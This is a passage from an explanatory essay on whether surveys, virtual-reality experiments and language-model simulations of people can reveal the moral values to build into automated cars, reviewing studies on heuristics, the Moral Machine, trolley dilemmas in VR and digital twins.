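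At 50 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver takes to react, then needs roughly another 14 metres to stop on a dry road. If a pedestrian steps out less than 21 metres ahead, the car reaches them before the driver has reacted. If the pedestrian is more than 35 metres away, the driver can stop. The driver can react but not stop in time only when the pedestrian is between those distances, and then usually has less than a second or so in which swerving might help. In that time the driver would have to notice who is standing to the side, how old they are and whose fault the situation is.

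Drivers rarely seem to weigh one person's safety against another's in an emergency. Adams (1994), in *Review of the Literature on Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers*, found that they tend to brake rather than steer, even when steering would be more likely to avoid the collision. Drivers practise braking every day, and they can do it without knowing whether the next lane is free. A driver who brakes in a straight line and hits a child may therefore have had no preference between the child and the cyclist in the next lane.

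This limits what researchers can learn about values from accident records. Attribute weights fitted to emergency manoeuvres would mostly reflect reflexes, visibility and habit. Even the 1.9-second limit in Zhang and Huang's experiment gave people more time than an emergency would, because the clock started after they had read about the situation.

Drivers make more deliberate choices before an emergency, especially about speed. A driver doing 40 km/h can stop for a pedestrian 30 metres away, while a driver doing 50 km/h hits the pedestrian at nearly 30 km/h. A driver's usual speed outside a school may therefore reveal more about how they weigh a stranger's safety against their own time than anything they do in the last second before a crash.

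### Why there is no single correction factor

Each cause would affect a different part of a survey about cars. The effects below are inferences from the experiments, because nobody has measured them on the road.

| Cause | How a real driver might differ from their own survey answer |
|---|---|
| The answer costs nothing | Protects themselves and their passengers more |
| Wanting to look good | Cares more about things that are awkward to admit, such as a victim's age |
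| Failing to imagine emotion | Depends on whether fear, reluctance to do harm or the urge to rescue is strongest |
| Misjudging one's own conduct | Resists some temptations better but makes fewer sacrifices |
| Missing details | Depends on the detail; uncertainty favours obeying rules |
| Shortage of time | Chooses more erratically or falls back on braking |
| Fear of blame | Stays in lane and within the law |

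Correcting for these differences would require changing some weights more than others, because multiplying them all by the same number would leave the car's decisions unchanged.

In the earlier example, a car can either run a red light or leave somebody with severe trauma. In the published weights for non-critical cases, the trauma lowers an outcome's score by 2.01 points and running the light lowers it by 1.01, so the car runs the light. If hurry only made people half as consistent, both numbers would halve and the car would still run the light. But if fear of blame doubled the effect of the red light and left the effect of the trauma unchanged, running the light would lower the score by 2.02 points, and the car would stop.

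## When does a fitted model describe a shortcut and not a value?

Fear, blame and haste may lead people to act differently from how they answered a survey. But a fitted model can also misdescribe the answers themselves, even when people answer calmly. A logit model treats people as if they weighed every attribute against every other, but they may be doing something simpler, especially in a survey as demanding as the one about cars.

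In psychology, a heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the information. Somebody who follows a lexicographic rule compares options on the attribute they care about most and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Other people ignore some attributes altogether, or reduce a quantity to a yes or no. Others use tallying, which gives an option one point for each attribute on which it is better, whatever the size of the difference.

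### Different rules, identical answers

In an invented case, a woman judges a car's options by three yes/no attributes: whether somebody gets injured, whether the car breaks the law and whether it damages the environment. She follows a strict lexicographic rule in that order, so she would accept any amount of lawbreaking and environmental damage to prevent an injury.

A researcher who doesn't know this shows her all 28 pairs of outcomes and fits a weighted sum to her answers. Weights of −4 for an injury, −2 for a broken law and −1 for environmental damage reproduce every choice. They work because each one is larger in size than all the later ones combined. A broken law plus environmental damage comes to −3, which is still better than an injury at −4.

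If environmental damage is instead measured from 0 to 10, with the old "yes" counting as 1, ten points of damage without an injury score −10, while an injury without damage scores −4. The injury therefore gets the higher score, but the woman would never choose it over damage, however long the scale.

The researcher could repair the formula with weights of −22, −11 and −1, which reproduce the respondent's choices on the longer scale. But those weights, like countless others, would also have fitted the original 28 answers. The respondent has no rate of exchange between injuries and damage, although the fitted ratio of four to one looks like one. A man who does think an injury is as bad as four points of damage, and a broken law as bad as two, would give the same 28 answers.

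The table adds somebody who counts advantages.

| Outcome A | Outcome B | Strict order chooses | Weights of 4, 2 and 1 choose | Counting advantages chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken law and 1 point of damage | Injury | A | A (−3 against −4) | B (two advantages against one) |
| 10 points of damage | Injury | A | B (−10 against −4) | Neither (one advantage each) |
| Broken law | 10 points of damage | A or B? B breaks no law, so B | A (−2 against −10) | Neither (one advantage each) |

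A good fit to a survey therefore can't show which process produced the answers. The problem gets worse when one set of weights has to describe everybody. In an earlier example, the published weights implied that 73 people in 100 would rather run a red light than leave somebody with severe trauma. Perhaps everybody weighs the two and leans slightly towards running the light, or perhaps 73 people always put trauma first and 27 always put the law first, without weighing them at all.

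### How people choose who gets a kidney

Some of the best evidence on how people make moral choices comes from studies of kidney allocation. Researchers show people two imaginary patients and ask which one should get the only available kidney.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public while they chose which of two patients should get a transplant. Half used thresholds or otherwise counted some steps on a scale more than others. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes a child enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Another compared the years of life a transplant would add, and considered dependents only if the years were close. A third participant gave each patient one point per advantage,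 for a score of three to two, despite thinking some advantages mattered more than others. Some participants counted only young dependents.

A simple weighted sum adds as much for a second child as for the first, and gives dependents the same weight whatever their age. Gros and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving each level of an attribute its own weight, which allows for thresholds. Their model also has separate weights for critical and non-critical cases, so the importance of the other attributes can depend on how severe the physical harm is. But within each kind of case, one attribute's importance can't depend on another.

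Yet when the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said assigning weights to features came closest to what they did. They could say which features mattered more but not by how much. They also often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide, so their accounts are imperfect evidence too.

If people use rules like these, a model built from rules might predict their choices better. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested one that transforms each feature, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "any", and then adds up the results. It learns the transformations from each person's choices. In two sets of kidney choices, from 55 people in total, it correctly predicted an average of 90% of the choices held back for testing. Ordinary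 logistic regression, the two-option version of the logit model, predicted 90% in one set and 89% in the other.

The difference was larger for five simulated decision-makers that followed rules people had described in interviews. One of them gave a patient one point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, one for having any dependents and one for having waited more than six years, with some random noise added. Across the five, the two-step model averaged 89% and logistic regression 85%. The two-step model also recovered the jumps at the first dependent and after six years.

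That is good evidence that the method can find a heuristic when there is one. With real people, nobody knows the true rule, and a gain of a percentage point or less is weak evidence for one account of their thinking over another. The two-step model also still adds up scores at the end, so somebody who follows a strict order of priority would appear in it as a person with very unequal scores, much like the woman with weights of 4, 2 and 1.

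### People who contradict themselves

People also sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on pairs that nearly everybody agreed about, and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that 6% to 20% of answers changed, depending on the pair. Such reversals put an upper limit, called the noise ceiling, on how accurate any model can be.

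Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

Conflict between features seems to affect the steadiness of answers more than the number of differing features does. In the larger sample, answers were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the split was four to four, although all eight features differed in both cases. An even split may be hard for somebody who weighs everything, because the totals are close, while somebody who only counts advantages would have a tie and might pick either patient. It is therefore not possible to tell from unsteady answers alone which of the two a person is doing.

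Boerstler and colleagues also showed how easily a fitted model can mislead. They invented a decision-maker who always follows a strict lexicographic rule, and applied the rule to the pairs that real participants had seen. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | Average share of pairs on which they agree |
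|---|---|
| Different sessions of the invented rule-follower | 88% to 90% |
| Different sessions of the same real person | 80% to 85% |
| Different real people | 73% to 80% |

The rule-follower's models disagreed on about one pair in ten, although the rule never changed. Much of the apparent change in real people's values may therefore come from fitting a model to about 60 answers. But real people's models disagreed more often, so the participants did seem to vary how they decided.

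In a study by Keswani and colleagues, two groups that together made up about half of the 404 participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and started taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The paper notes that a designer should probably disregard the later answers in the first case and prefer them in the second, but a designer can't tell from the choices alone which case applies.

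### The Moral Machine and the missing option

A survey's format can also make people appear to hold values they reject. The best-known dispute about this is over the Moral Machine, which collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, a respondent had to choose between two outcomes in each of 13 accidents involving a self-driving car with failed brakes.

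Researchers soon wanted to use the answers to guide machines. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) based automated decisions on 18 million of these comparisons from 1.3 million people. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes how a car could apply the method by scoring outcomes with society's combined weights, much as it would with an ethical goal function. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to treating survey data as a proxy for moral facts, and notes that Edmond Awad, one of the experiment's creators, said its original purpose was purely descriptive. Researchers still use the results as a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their choices are from the human average.

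The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, questioned whether the experiment described people's preferences correctly. They asked people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. In one comparison, a group had to choose between saving men and saving women, and 87.7% chose women. Another group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did.

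The two figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because a forced question about a single attribute shows which way people lean but not how strongly. Someone who thinks sex should be irrelevant but has to answer may follow a very slight inclination, and nearly everyone else may do the same.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing while "treat equally" did not, which made it more attractive. Bigman and Gray had already tried a version in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, according to Awad and colleagues, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore social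 status. The wording affected people's answers, but it can't explain the whole result.

The reply also presented unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. The most common setting for gender and fitness was the middle, which valued both sides equally, but for age users still favoured the young and the middle was not the most common setting. The original experiment had found only weak preferences on gender and fitness. Each slider started near the position implied by the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final setting.

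Even the creators found that people favoured high-status characters when choosing between accidents, but preferred to treat everybody equally when using the sliders. Awad and colleagues interpret the choices as a possible implicit bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on.

They also argue that anybody who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing between accidents, and that if millions had done so, age would have had no effect in the results. But the effect disappears only if nearly everybody ignores age. Suppose 80 people in 100 ignore it, and the other 20 always spare the younger person. When nothing else favours either outcome, the 80 split evenly, so 60 people spare the younger person and 40 the older. The fitted model then gives youth a small positive weight. A car that always chooses the outcome with the highest score would spare the younger person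 in every such case, although 80 of the 100 people wanted it to ignore age.

### Values that single choices cannot reveal

Some values concern how a machine behaves across many cases. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that forced choices between two options can miss such values completely.

One of their examples has two goods and two possible recipients, here called Anna and Ben. Somebody wants each of them to get something, so the first good should go to Anna if the second is going to Ben, and to Ben if the second is going to Anna. Asked only about the first good, this person has equally strong reasons for both answers, so the answer depends entirely on whatever else they care about. A researcher could collect any number of such answers and still be unable to distinguish this person from somebody who doesn't care about fairness.

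Flanigan and Si show that the same can happen with equal treatment, the principle that cases differing only in something like a person's gender should have the same result. A car violates this principle only by treating two such cases differently, so no answer about a single case reveals whether somebody holds it. The proof assumes that people give equal consideration to everything the car might do in other cases. Somebody who expects the car to favour the young in all other cases might answer differently, and their concern for equal treatment could then show up in the data.

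Forced choices also hide the difference between not caring and being torn. A choice can be hard because neither option matters, as when a trolley must hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, or because both matter a great deal, as when choosing between one's mother and 1,000 strangers. A person who has to answer may fall back on a single attribute or pick at random. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that such answers reduced the accuracy of the fitted model, severely on some measures and modestly on others. When the simulated people could say they were undecided, the researchers needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences. The "neither" option in the car survey is a poor substitute because it could mean indifference, inner conflict or a wish that the car do nothing.

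### Can a heuristic be a value?

The rule "never weigh age" is by definition a heuristic because it ignores part of the information, but it may also be the result of careful thought. Bigman and Gray point out that Germany's ethics code for automated driving lists equal treatment among its guidelines. Some participants in the kidney study also worried about age discrimination, and two suggested giving lower priority only to patients who were much older than the others.

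In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, one participant refused to count dependents on the moral ground that the suffering is enormous either way. Another, faced with what they called a really difficult choice, said that "in a spot of indecisiveness" they went with the years of life gained. Both ignored information, and their choices could look alike in a data set. But the first participant would probably want a hospital to follow their rule, while the second was looking for a way to reach a decision.

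We can test whether a rule expresses a value by checking whether the person still endorses it when the task is easy, there is plenty of time and the consequences are clear. The rule's simplicity is a poor test. The goal function's harm-first rule could be a value or a shortcut, because nobody has asked people to defend it in cases where following it would mean giving up a lot.

### Telling shortcuts from values

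Asking people for their reasons is the most direct approach. A researcher could show participants the rule their choices seem to follow and ask whether they want a car to follow it in every case, including awkward ones. People may invent reasons after choosing, and the question can change their minds. Four of the 20 kidney participants changed an opinion while explaining it. Interviews are therefore less useful for recording existing preferences, but may be more useful for finding out what people think after reflection.

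Researchers can also record what people look at, either by tracking eye movements or by covering the entries in a table and letting participants uncover them one at a time. Somebody who compares attributes in a strict order, starting with physical harm, would check physical harm in both outcomes and stop if one was better. Somebody who weighs everything would uncover nearly the whole table. These records can show that an attribute played no part in a choice, because the person never saw it. They are weaker evidence about an attribute the person did see, since somebody may read a victim's age and then refuse to consider it.

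Varying the number of attributes helps distinguish a shortcut from a value. The same people could compare a red light with somebody's trauma, first in a table with only those two attributes and then in one with all six. If they consider the law in the small table but ignore it in the large one, its low weight in the large table probably reflects the effort involved. People who refuse on principle to consider age should ignore it in both. The kidney interviews began with a similarly simple task, a comparison of two patients who differed only on two features that the participant had called relevant.

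Finally, researchers can fit rival models to the same answers and test them on choices where their predictions differ. A random sample of held-back answers is unlikely to contain many such choices, which may be why the kidney models scored almost the same. In the invented example, researchers would fit both models to the woman's answers to the yes/no questions, then offer her a choice between an injury and ten points of damage.

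The car survey could use a similar series of pairs, in which one outcome involves only a minor injury and the other involves no injury but increasing amounts of trauma, lawbreaking and environmental destruction. If a person switches at some point, that point shows roughly how much of the other harms they would accept to avoid the injury. Someone who never switches may hold a strict rule, at least within that range. People contradict themselves fairly often on difficult pairs, so the researcher would have to repeat the choices near the switch to check that it wasn't a slip.

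## Can virtual reality stand in for the real situation?

Researchers could run all of these tests with written tables like those in the car survey, but tables don't show traffic or faces. Virtual reality, the method Aliman and Kester suggested, can show both without putting real pedestrians in danger. Participants usually wear a headset that displays a three-dimensional scene and shifts the view as they turn their heads, though some researchers also call scenes on an ordinary monitor virtual reality.

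*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 26 experiments and concludes that people are generally more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than on paper. Pucci and Gagliardi also believe the technology captures "actual moral behavior rather than mere verbal judgments", though this is much harder to show.

### Pushing a virtual man

Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014), in *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, gave 40 people the same trolley-style dilemmas both as text and as animated scenes on a monitor. On average, participants sacrificed one person to save several in 76% of the written dilemmas and 95% of the virtual ones. The gap was larger among those who read the text first. Those who started with the virtual version tended to make the same choices in the text version, perhaps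 to be consistent.

*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) tested the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would save people from a train, both in writing and in virtual reality. Twenty participants read it along with nine other dilemmas. Four said it was acceptable to push the man, and two said they would do it. Another 20 wore a headset that placed them on a virtual bridge behind a large man. After half a minute, a voice told them that a train was coming, and later that they could save the people on the track by pushing him. They had ten seconds to do so with a joystick, while the people below shouted for help. Fourteen pushed him. A second experiment with 62 people had a similar result.

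*Would you do it?* (Niforatos, Palma and colleagues, 2020) found a much smaller difference. Thirty people decided whether to pull a lever that would save five people and kill one. Each person decided five times, with the one being a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man. They did this both on paper and with a headset, where they made a pulling gesture. The share of lever pulls rose from 76.7% on paper to 82% with the headset, which the researchers report as significant. The published test statistic implies that only 12 of the 150 answers changed between formats, ten towards pulling and two away from it. The test also treats the 150 answers as independent, although each person gave five.

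Other teams have made similar comparisons. Terbeck and colleagues (2021) used the footbridge dilemma, as did Maćkiewicz, Wodowski and Andrusiewicz in *Why do people seem to be more utilitarian in VR* (2023). Liu and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of dilemma.

| Experiment | Participants | Dilemma | Chose sacrifice on paper | Chose sacrifice in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | 40 | Lever | 76% | 95% |
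| Niforatos and colleagues | 30 | Lever | 77% | 82% |
| Francis and colleagues, first experiment | 40 | Footbridge | 10% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, second experiment | 62 | Footbridge | 10% | 63% |
| Terbeck and colleagues | 107 | Footbridge | 31% | 43% |
| Maćkiewicz and colleagues | 82 | Footbridge | 18% | 53% |
| Liu and colleagues | 60 | Both | 18% | 36% |

The difference is in the same direction in every row, but its size ranges from 5 to 60 percentage points. The share of people who pushed the virtual man also varied between experiments, from 43% to 70%, so a researcher who wanted to correct a written survey would not know which figure to use. Survey answers about the lever may need little correction, since Navarrete and colleagues (2012) found that about 90% of people saved the five in virtual reality, which is close to the result of a large written survey.

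### What else changes with the format?

Francis and colleagues' virtual reality version differed from the written one in many ways. Participants saw the scene through their own eyes, the train moved, the victims had bodies and voices, and participants had to act with their hands. They had also just practised pushing a virtual object with the joystick, and somebody had suggested the push to them moments before. Any of these differences could have made them more willing to push.

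A popular explanation is that virtual reality makes the consequences of doing nothing more vivid. People who can see and hear five workers about to die may care more about saving them and less about the wrongness of pushing. Maćkiewicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments. When they made the deaths less noticeable, about half of the participants still pushed, far more than on paper. When they made the deaths more noticeable with stronger sights and sounds, it made no significant difference. In *Simulating Moral Actions* (2017), Francis's team had participants push with a robotic arm and no view of the victims, and 54% sacrificed the man, compared with 41% who approved on paper. Vividness therefore seems to explain at most part of the difference.

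The physical action does not seem to explain much either. When Maćkiewicz and colleagues let people sacrifice the victim with a gesture instead of a push, nearly the same proportion did so (55% and 53%). In another of Francis's experiments, 25 people could sacrifice the man by pushing a lifelike sculpture, and 56% did, compared with 63% in the ordinary virtual version. These figures don't support Pucci and Gagliardi's claim that the sense of touch reinforced the tendency to sacrifice.

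The role of emotion is the hardest to establish. Headsets raise people's heart rates, but Navarrete and colleagues found that more aroused participants were less willing to sacrifice someone, while Patil and colleagues found that they were more willing. The reasons people give don't resolve this. According to one account discussed in *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* (2019), people who act in a virtual scene think more about the consequences for themselves. But when Terbeck and colleagues asked participants for their reasons, those in virtual reality talked more about the victims and less about themselves than those who had read the text.

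People alone with an experimenter might push because they think they are expected to, but this cause is easier to rule out. Kissel and colleagues (2023) recruited 33 people who used their own headsets at home, and 60% of those who faced the footbridge still pushed. Even without an experimenter present, though, a simulation can still seem like a game that people are meant to play.

### Drawings and animations of traffic

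Gros and colleagues made the closest comparison of formats for the ethics of automated cars. They showed 103 people black-and-white drawings of traffic scenes and 101 others animated versions, both with a short text. Some scenes were emergencies, such as a car with failed brakes approaching two pedestrians, and others were everyday situations, such as an empty car choosing its position on a narrow road with a pedestrian on one side and a wheelchair user on the other. As in the earlier attribute study, participants rated how relevant each attribute was. The researchers chose animations over headsets so that people would judge as observers rather than as drivers or victims.

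In everyday scenes, the average relevance rating for avoiding damage to the car fell from 3.8 with drawings to 3.1 with animations, while the rating for physical harm rose from 3.58 to 3.77. In emergencies, the rating for the pedestrian's moral responsibility rose from 3.12 to 3.55. Perceived vulnerability and social status were also rated higher with animations. Gros and colleagues interpret these changes as a shift towards utilitarianism. But participants only rated relevance, and someone can find a pedestrian's responsibility more relevant without wanting the car to minimise total harm.

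Another result suggests a simpler explanation. People who saw drawings of everyday scenes recognised them as non-critical 60% of the time, compared with 50% for animations. Gros and colleagues suggest that motion made harmless scenes look more dangerous. Even with drawings, people rate harm higher and damage to the car lower in emergencies. If the animations made an ordinary scene look like an emergency, the ratings would change in this way even if people's values stayed the same.

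The formats also differed in colour, depth, background and realism, and Gros and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause. They also did not assign people to the formats at random, because they studied the two groups about a year apart. Still, if researchers building a goal function choose the attributes with the highest ratings, the choice between a drawing and an animation could affect which attributes they include.

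### Virtual driving

Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) had 105 people drive a virtual car and choose which of two obstacles to hit. The obstacles were objects, animals and people. The researchers gave each obstacle a single number for the value of its life, which amounts to a goal function with one attribute. This model predicted the choices well, especially when people had more time. Under a shorter time limit, they chose less consistently.

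The time limit may have lowered the scale without changing the ranking of obstacles. The researchers took the inconsistency as evidence that hurried people make such decisions less reliably, and argued that machines should make them instead. They also argued that engineers should base a machine's ethics on human decisions "made in the same context". These arguments are in some tension, because the context of a real emergency includes the hurry.

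In 2019, Sütfeld's team compared written traffic dilemmas with naturalistic scenes, and monitors with headsets, in two studies of 85 and 93 people. The format made little difference, and people preferred to spare the young over the old and women over men in every version.

The footbridge experiments seem to contradict this because they test whether people are willing to act at all, whereas the driving task mostly tests how they rank the victims. The lever experiment by Niforatos and colleagues fits this distinction. In both formats, participants were much less willing to sacrifice the child (40% on paper and 50% in virtual reality) than any of the adults (80% or more). Virtual reality may therefore change people's readiness to act more than it changes whom they want to protect. That would be good news for a goal function, which depends on the trade-offs between attributes. But these studies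 compared kinds of victims and did not test how people weigh somebody's trauma against a red light or environmental damage.

More realistic driving can also make choices harder to interpret. In a simulator study by Samuel and colleagues (2020), 32 drivers had two seconds, in poor visibility, to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one. Only 43% avoided the group. When the other path was empty, 62.5% did, so more than a third of drivers hit five people when they could have hit nobody, an outcome they can't have preferred. Eye tracking showed that drivers glanced to the sides less often in the critical moments, so many may never have noticed the alternative. Anyone who fitted attribute weights to these choices would mistake failures of attention for moral preferences.

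Simulators are even less informative about what drivers would do to save themselves, because the drivers are in no real danger. Bergmann and colleagues (2018) found that 70% of people in a virtual car were willing to sacrifice themselves when five to seven pedestrians were in danger. Wang and colleagues (2023) had 60 people on a virtual mountain road choose between their own life and a pedestrian's. Most sacrificed themselves, and more did so with 5 seconds to decide than with 30. In a study of 15 people by Benvegnù and colleagues (2021), nobody did, though the situations differed across the three studies.

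### Is a virtual choice closer to a real one?

A virtual choice that differs from a written one is not necessarily more realistic. In the first footbridge experiment by Francis and colleagues, the virtual figure of 70% is closer to real behaviour than the written figure of 10% only if more than 40% of people would push a real man off a real bridge, and nobody knows whether that many would.

To test whether virtual reality can stand in for the real situation, a study needs a group that faces it for real, just as a test of a remedy for hypothetical bias needs a group that pays real money. Without this third group, a comparison between text and virtual reality cannot answer the question, however large the sample. Navarrete and colleagues noted that real actions have greater legal, physical and emotional consequences, and described virtual reality as an "important intermediate step".

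The experiments with mice and children's meals offer only indirect help, because people were more willing to act in reality than in the survey with the mice, but less willing with the meals. A headset that always makes people more willing to act would therefore have brought survey answers closer to real behaviour in the mouse experiment and moved them further from it in the meal experiment.

Niforatos and colleagues also show how a simulation can lead people away from what they would really do. Another 30 participants had to make a captured bomber reveal where his bombs were. In virtual reality, they played an agent in a tie and sunglasses, with forceps and a syringe on the table. When the bomber had escaped and planned another attack, hardly anyone chose physical torture on paper, alone or combined with other methods, but about 70% of choices in virtual reality included it. The researchers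 take this as a sign that people seek retribution, but they admit that some participants may have combined methods out of curiosity. They still suggest that virtual dilemmas can produce "ecologically-valid" data (data that hold in everyday life) for training AI. However, they had no real interrogations to compare with, and it's hard to believe that most students would torture a real prisoner.

One experiment allows a comparison with earlier real behaviour. Slater and colleagues (2006) recreated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which people followed orders to give a stranger what they thought were increasingly painful electric shocks. In the new version the stranger was a computer character, and participants knew it. Many became distressed anyway, and some withdrew. When the character stopped responding, one participant called out "Hello?" to her several times and told the experimenter,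 apparently worried, that she wasn't answering. The philosophers Ramirez and LaBarge, in *Ethical issues with simulating the Bridge problem in VR* (2020), count the study as a replication of Milgram's results.

The virtual version of Milgram's experiment is good evidence that people can react to virtual victims as if they were real, even when the graphics are primitive. It is weaker evidence that they make the same choices for the same reasons as in the real situation. Milgram's participants believed they were hurting somebody, while those in the virtual version could carry on because they knew they weren't. The two studies also took place more than 40 years apart with different people, and neither required participants to trade one kind of harm against another.

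Some researchers ask participants how real a scene felt. In Jang and Wallraven's pilot study *Whom to Save?* (2024), 20 people fled a virtual tsunami and had to decide whom to rescue, and they reported that the scene felt realistic. Low ratings can reveal a bad simulation. But people can find a film realistic and still stay in their seats, so high ratings don't show that participants behaved as they would in a real tsunami.

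### Can some dilemmas be simulated at all?

Ramirez and LaBarge argue that no simulation could show what people would really do in the footbridge dilemma, and that it would be wrong to use a simulation that did. They distinguish the feeling of being inside a scene from a "virtually real" experience, which people treat as though it were happening. Someone playing a fantasy game may feel that they are standing on a castle wall, but they don't react to killing an enemy as they would to killing a real person.

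In their view, two qualities make an experience virtually real. "Perspectival fidelity" is how closely a simulation matches human perception, including eye height, field of view and the feel of objects. "Context-realism" is how well events in the scene follow the rules of the world as the participant understands them. Realistic behaviour by virtual people matters more than photographic detail.

Ramirez and LaBarge judge the simulation by Francis and colleagues to be poor because no path led to the bridge, nothing explained why anybody was there, and participants pushed with a device they would associate with games. Ramirez and LaBarge also say the man didn't respond to being pushed, though Francis and colleagues report that he shouted.

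Better design could fix most of these faults, but Ramirez and LaBarge think one is unavoidable. In the original thought experiment, the person on the bridge realises without help that the man's body would stop the trolley. A simulation has to convey this. If a voice suggests the push, participants may feel less responsible, or guess that the experimenter wants them to do it. If nobody suggests it, Ramirez and LaBarge predict that few people will think of it. They propose testing this with an experiment that leaves out the hint.

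Written dilemmas give the reader the same hint, so virtual reality is no worse than a questionnaire in this respect. But the hint makes both worse guides to real life, where thinking of an option is part of the decision.

Ramirez and LaBarge's ethical argument assumes that somebody solves these problems. A simulation that felt like killing a man could traumatise people. Researchers would have to warn participants, but the warning could change their behaviour. Screening out vulnerable people would leave an unusually resilient sample. Ramirez and LaBarge also worry that participants would learn to see others as tools for solving problems, which they think most moral theories would condemn.

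Rueda (2022), in *Hit by the Virtual Trolley*, replies that there is no evidence of such trauma. If stress were enough to rule out an experiment, it would also rule out the lever version, which 15 of 365 participants in the study by Navarrete and colleagues did not finish because of distress or discomfort. Rueda adds that Ramirez and LaBarge have not shown that a few minutes on a virtual bridge changes anyone's character, and that if it does, the roughly 40% who refuse to push might become better people. He also objects that Ramirez and LaBarge assume, without saying so, that pushing is wrong, which is the question the dilemma raises. He thinks warnings, the right to withdraw without losing payment, and psychological support afterwards would make the experiments acceptable.

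Rueda is right that the harm to character is speculative. His point about trauma is weaker, because it relies on existing simulations, and Ramirez and LaBarge don't think those feel real. Participants in a study may have shown little distress because they never took it seriously. Rueda also sets aside most of the practical objections, though he notes that later experiments had already made the push more physical. Researchers therefore still face a trade-off, because the features that would make a virtual death more informative would also make it more disturbing.

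Driving scenarios avoid part of the practical problem, because drivers don't need a voice to tell them that they can swerve. But several attributes in the goal function are hard to show in a moving scene. A driver can see that a pedestrian is a child and that the light is red, but not that the child will have severe trauma afterwards. A caption or a voice would have to explain this, which would bring back the disembodied narrator that Ramirez and LaBarge object to. Without the explanation, participants can't take the trauma into account.

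Everyday scenes avoid most of these difficulties. Drivers in a simulator can decide how much room to give a cyclist, or whether to cross briefly into a bus lane, in scenarios where nobody dies. The same people make such choices on real roads, so researchers could check whether they drive the same way there as in the simulator.

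## Can language models stand in for the people?

Driving simulators still need human drivers, and each driver can complete only a limited number of scenes. Some researchers hope to simulate the drivers too, using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They give a model a real person's interview transcript or survey records, then describe a situation and ask the model to answer as that person would. Repeating this with many people's records produces a simulated population. A researcher could check an ethical goal function by putting simulated drivers in a detailed traffic scene and comparing their choices with the function's.

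Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that language models don't get tired, that researchers can question them repeatedly, and that harmful scenarios carry no ethical risk. For example, researchers can present a model with a virtual death that would traumatise a human participant.

### A thousand simulated Americans

In the best-known attempt, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for roughly two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later.

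The researchers gave a language model a participant's interview transcript, survey answers or both, leaving out the answer they wanted to predict, and told it to imitate that person. They then compared the model's answer with the real one. Their benchmark was how consistent participants' own answers were over the two weeks, much like the noise ceiling in the kidney studies.

The first results, from 2024, became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is not the share of answers the simulations got right. It means that they predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeated them. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

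| Method of prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Same answer for everybody (the most common one, or the average in the games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

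Given interviews and surveys, the simulations captured much about individual attitudes. In the games, where choices had real consequences, they were no more accurate than a prediction that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players favoured the most profitable choices too strongly, and richer information about the person did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

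### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Peng and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models that each imitated one person using that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, and compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only 0.20.

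The twins scored much higher, at 75%, on a measure of how close each answer was to the real one. But the same language model scored 73% with no information about the person, and random answers scored 63%.

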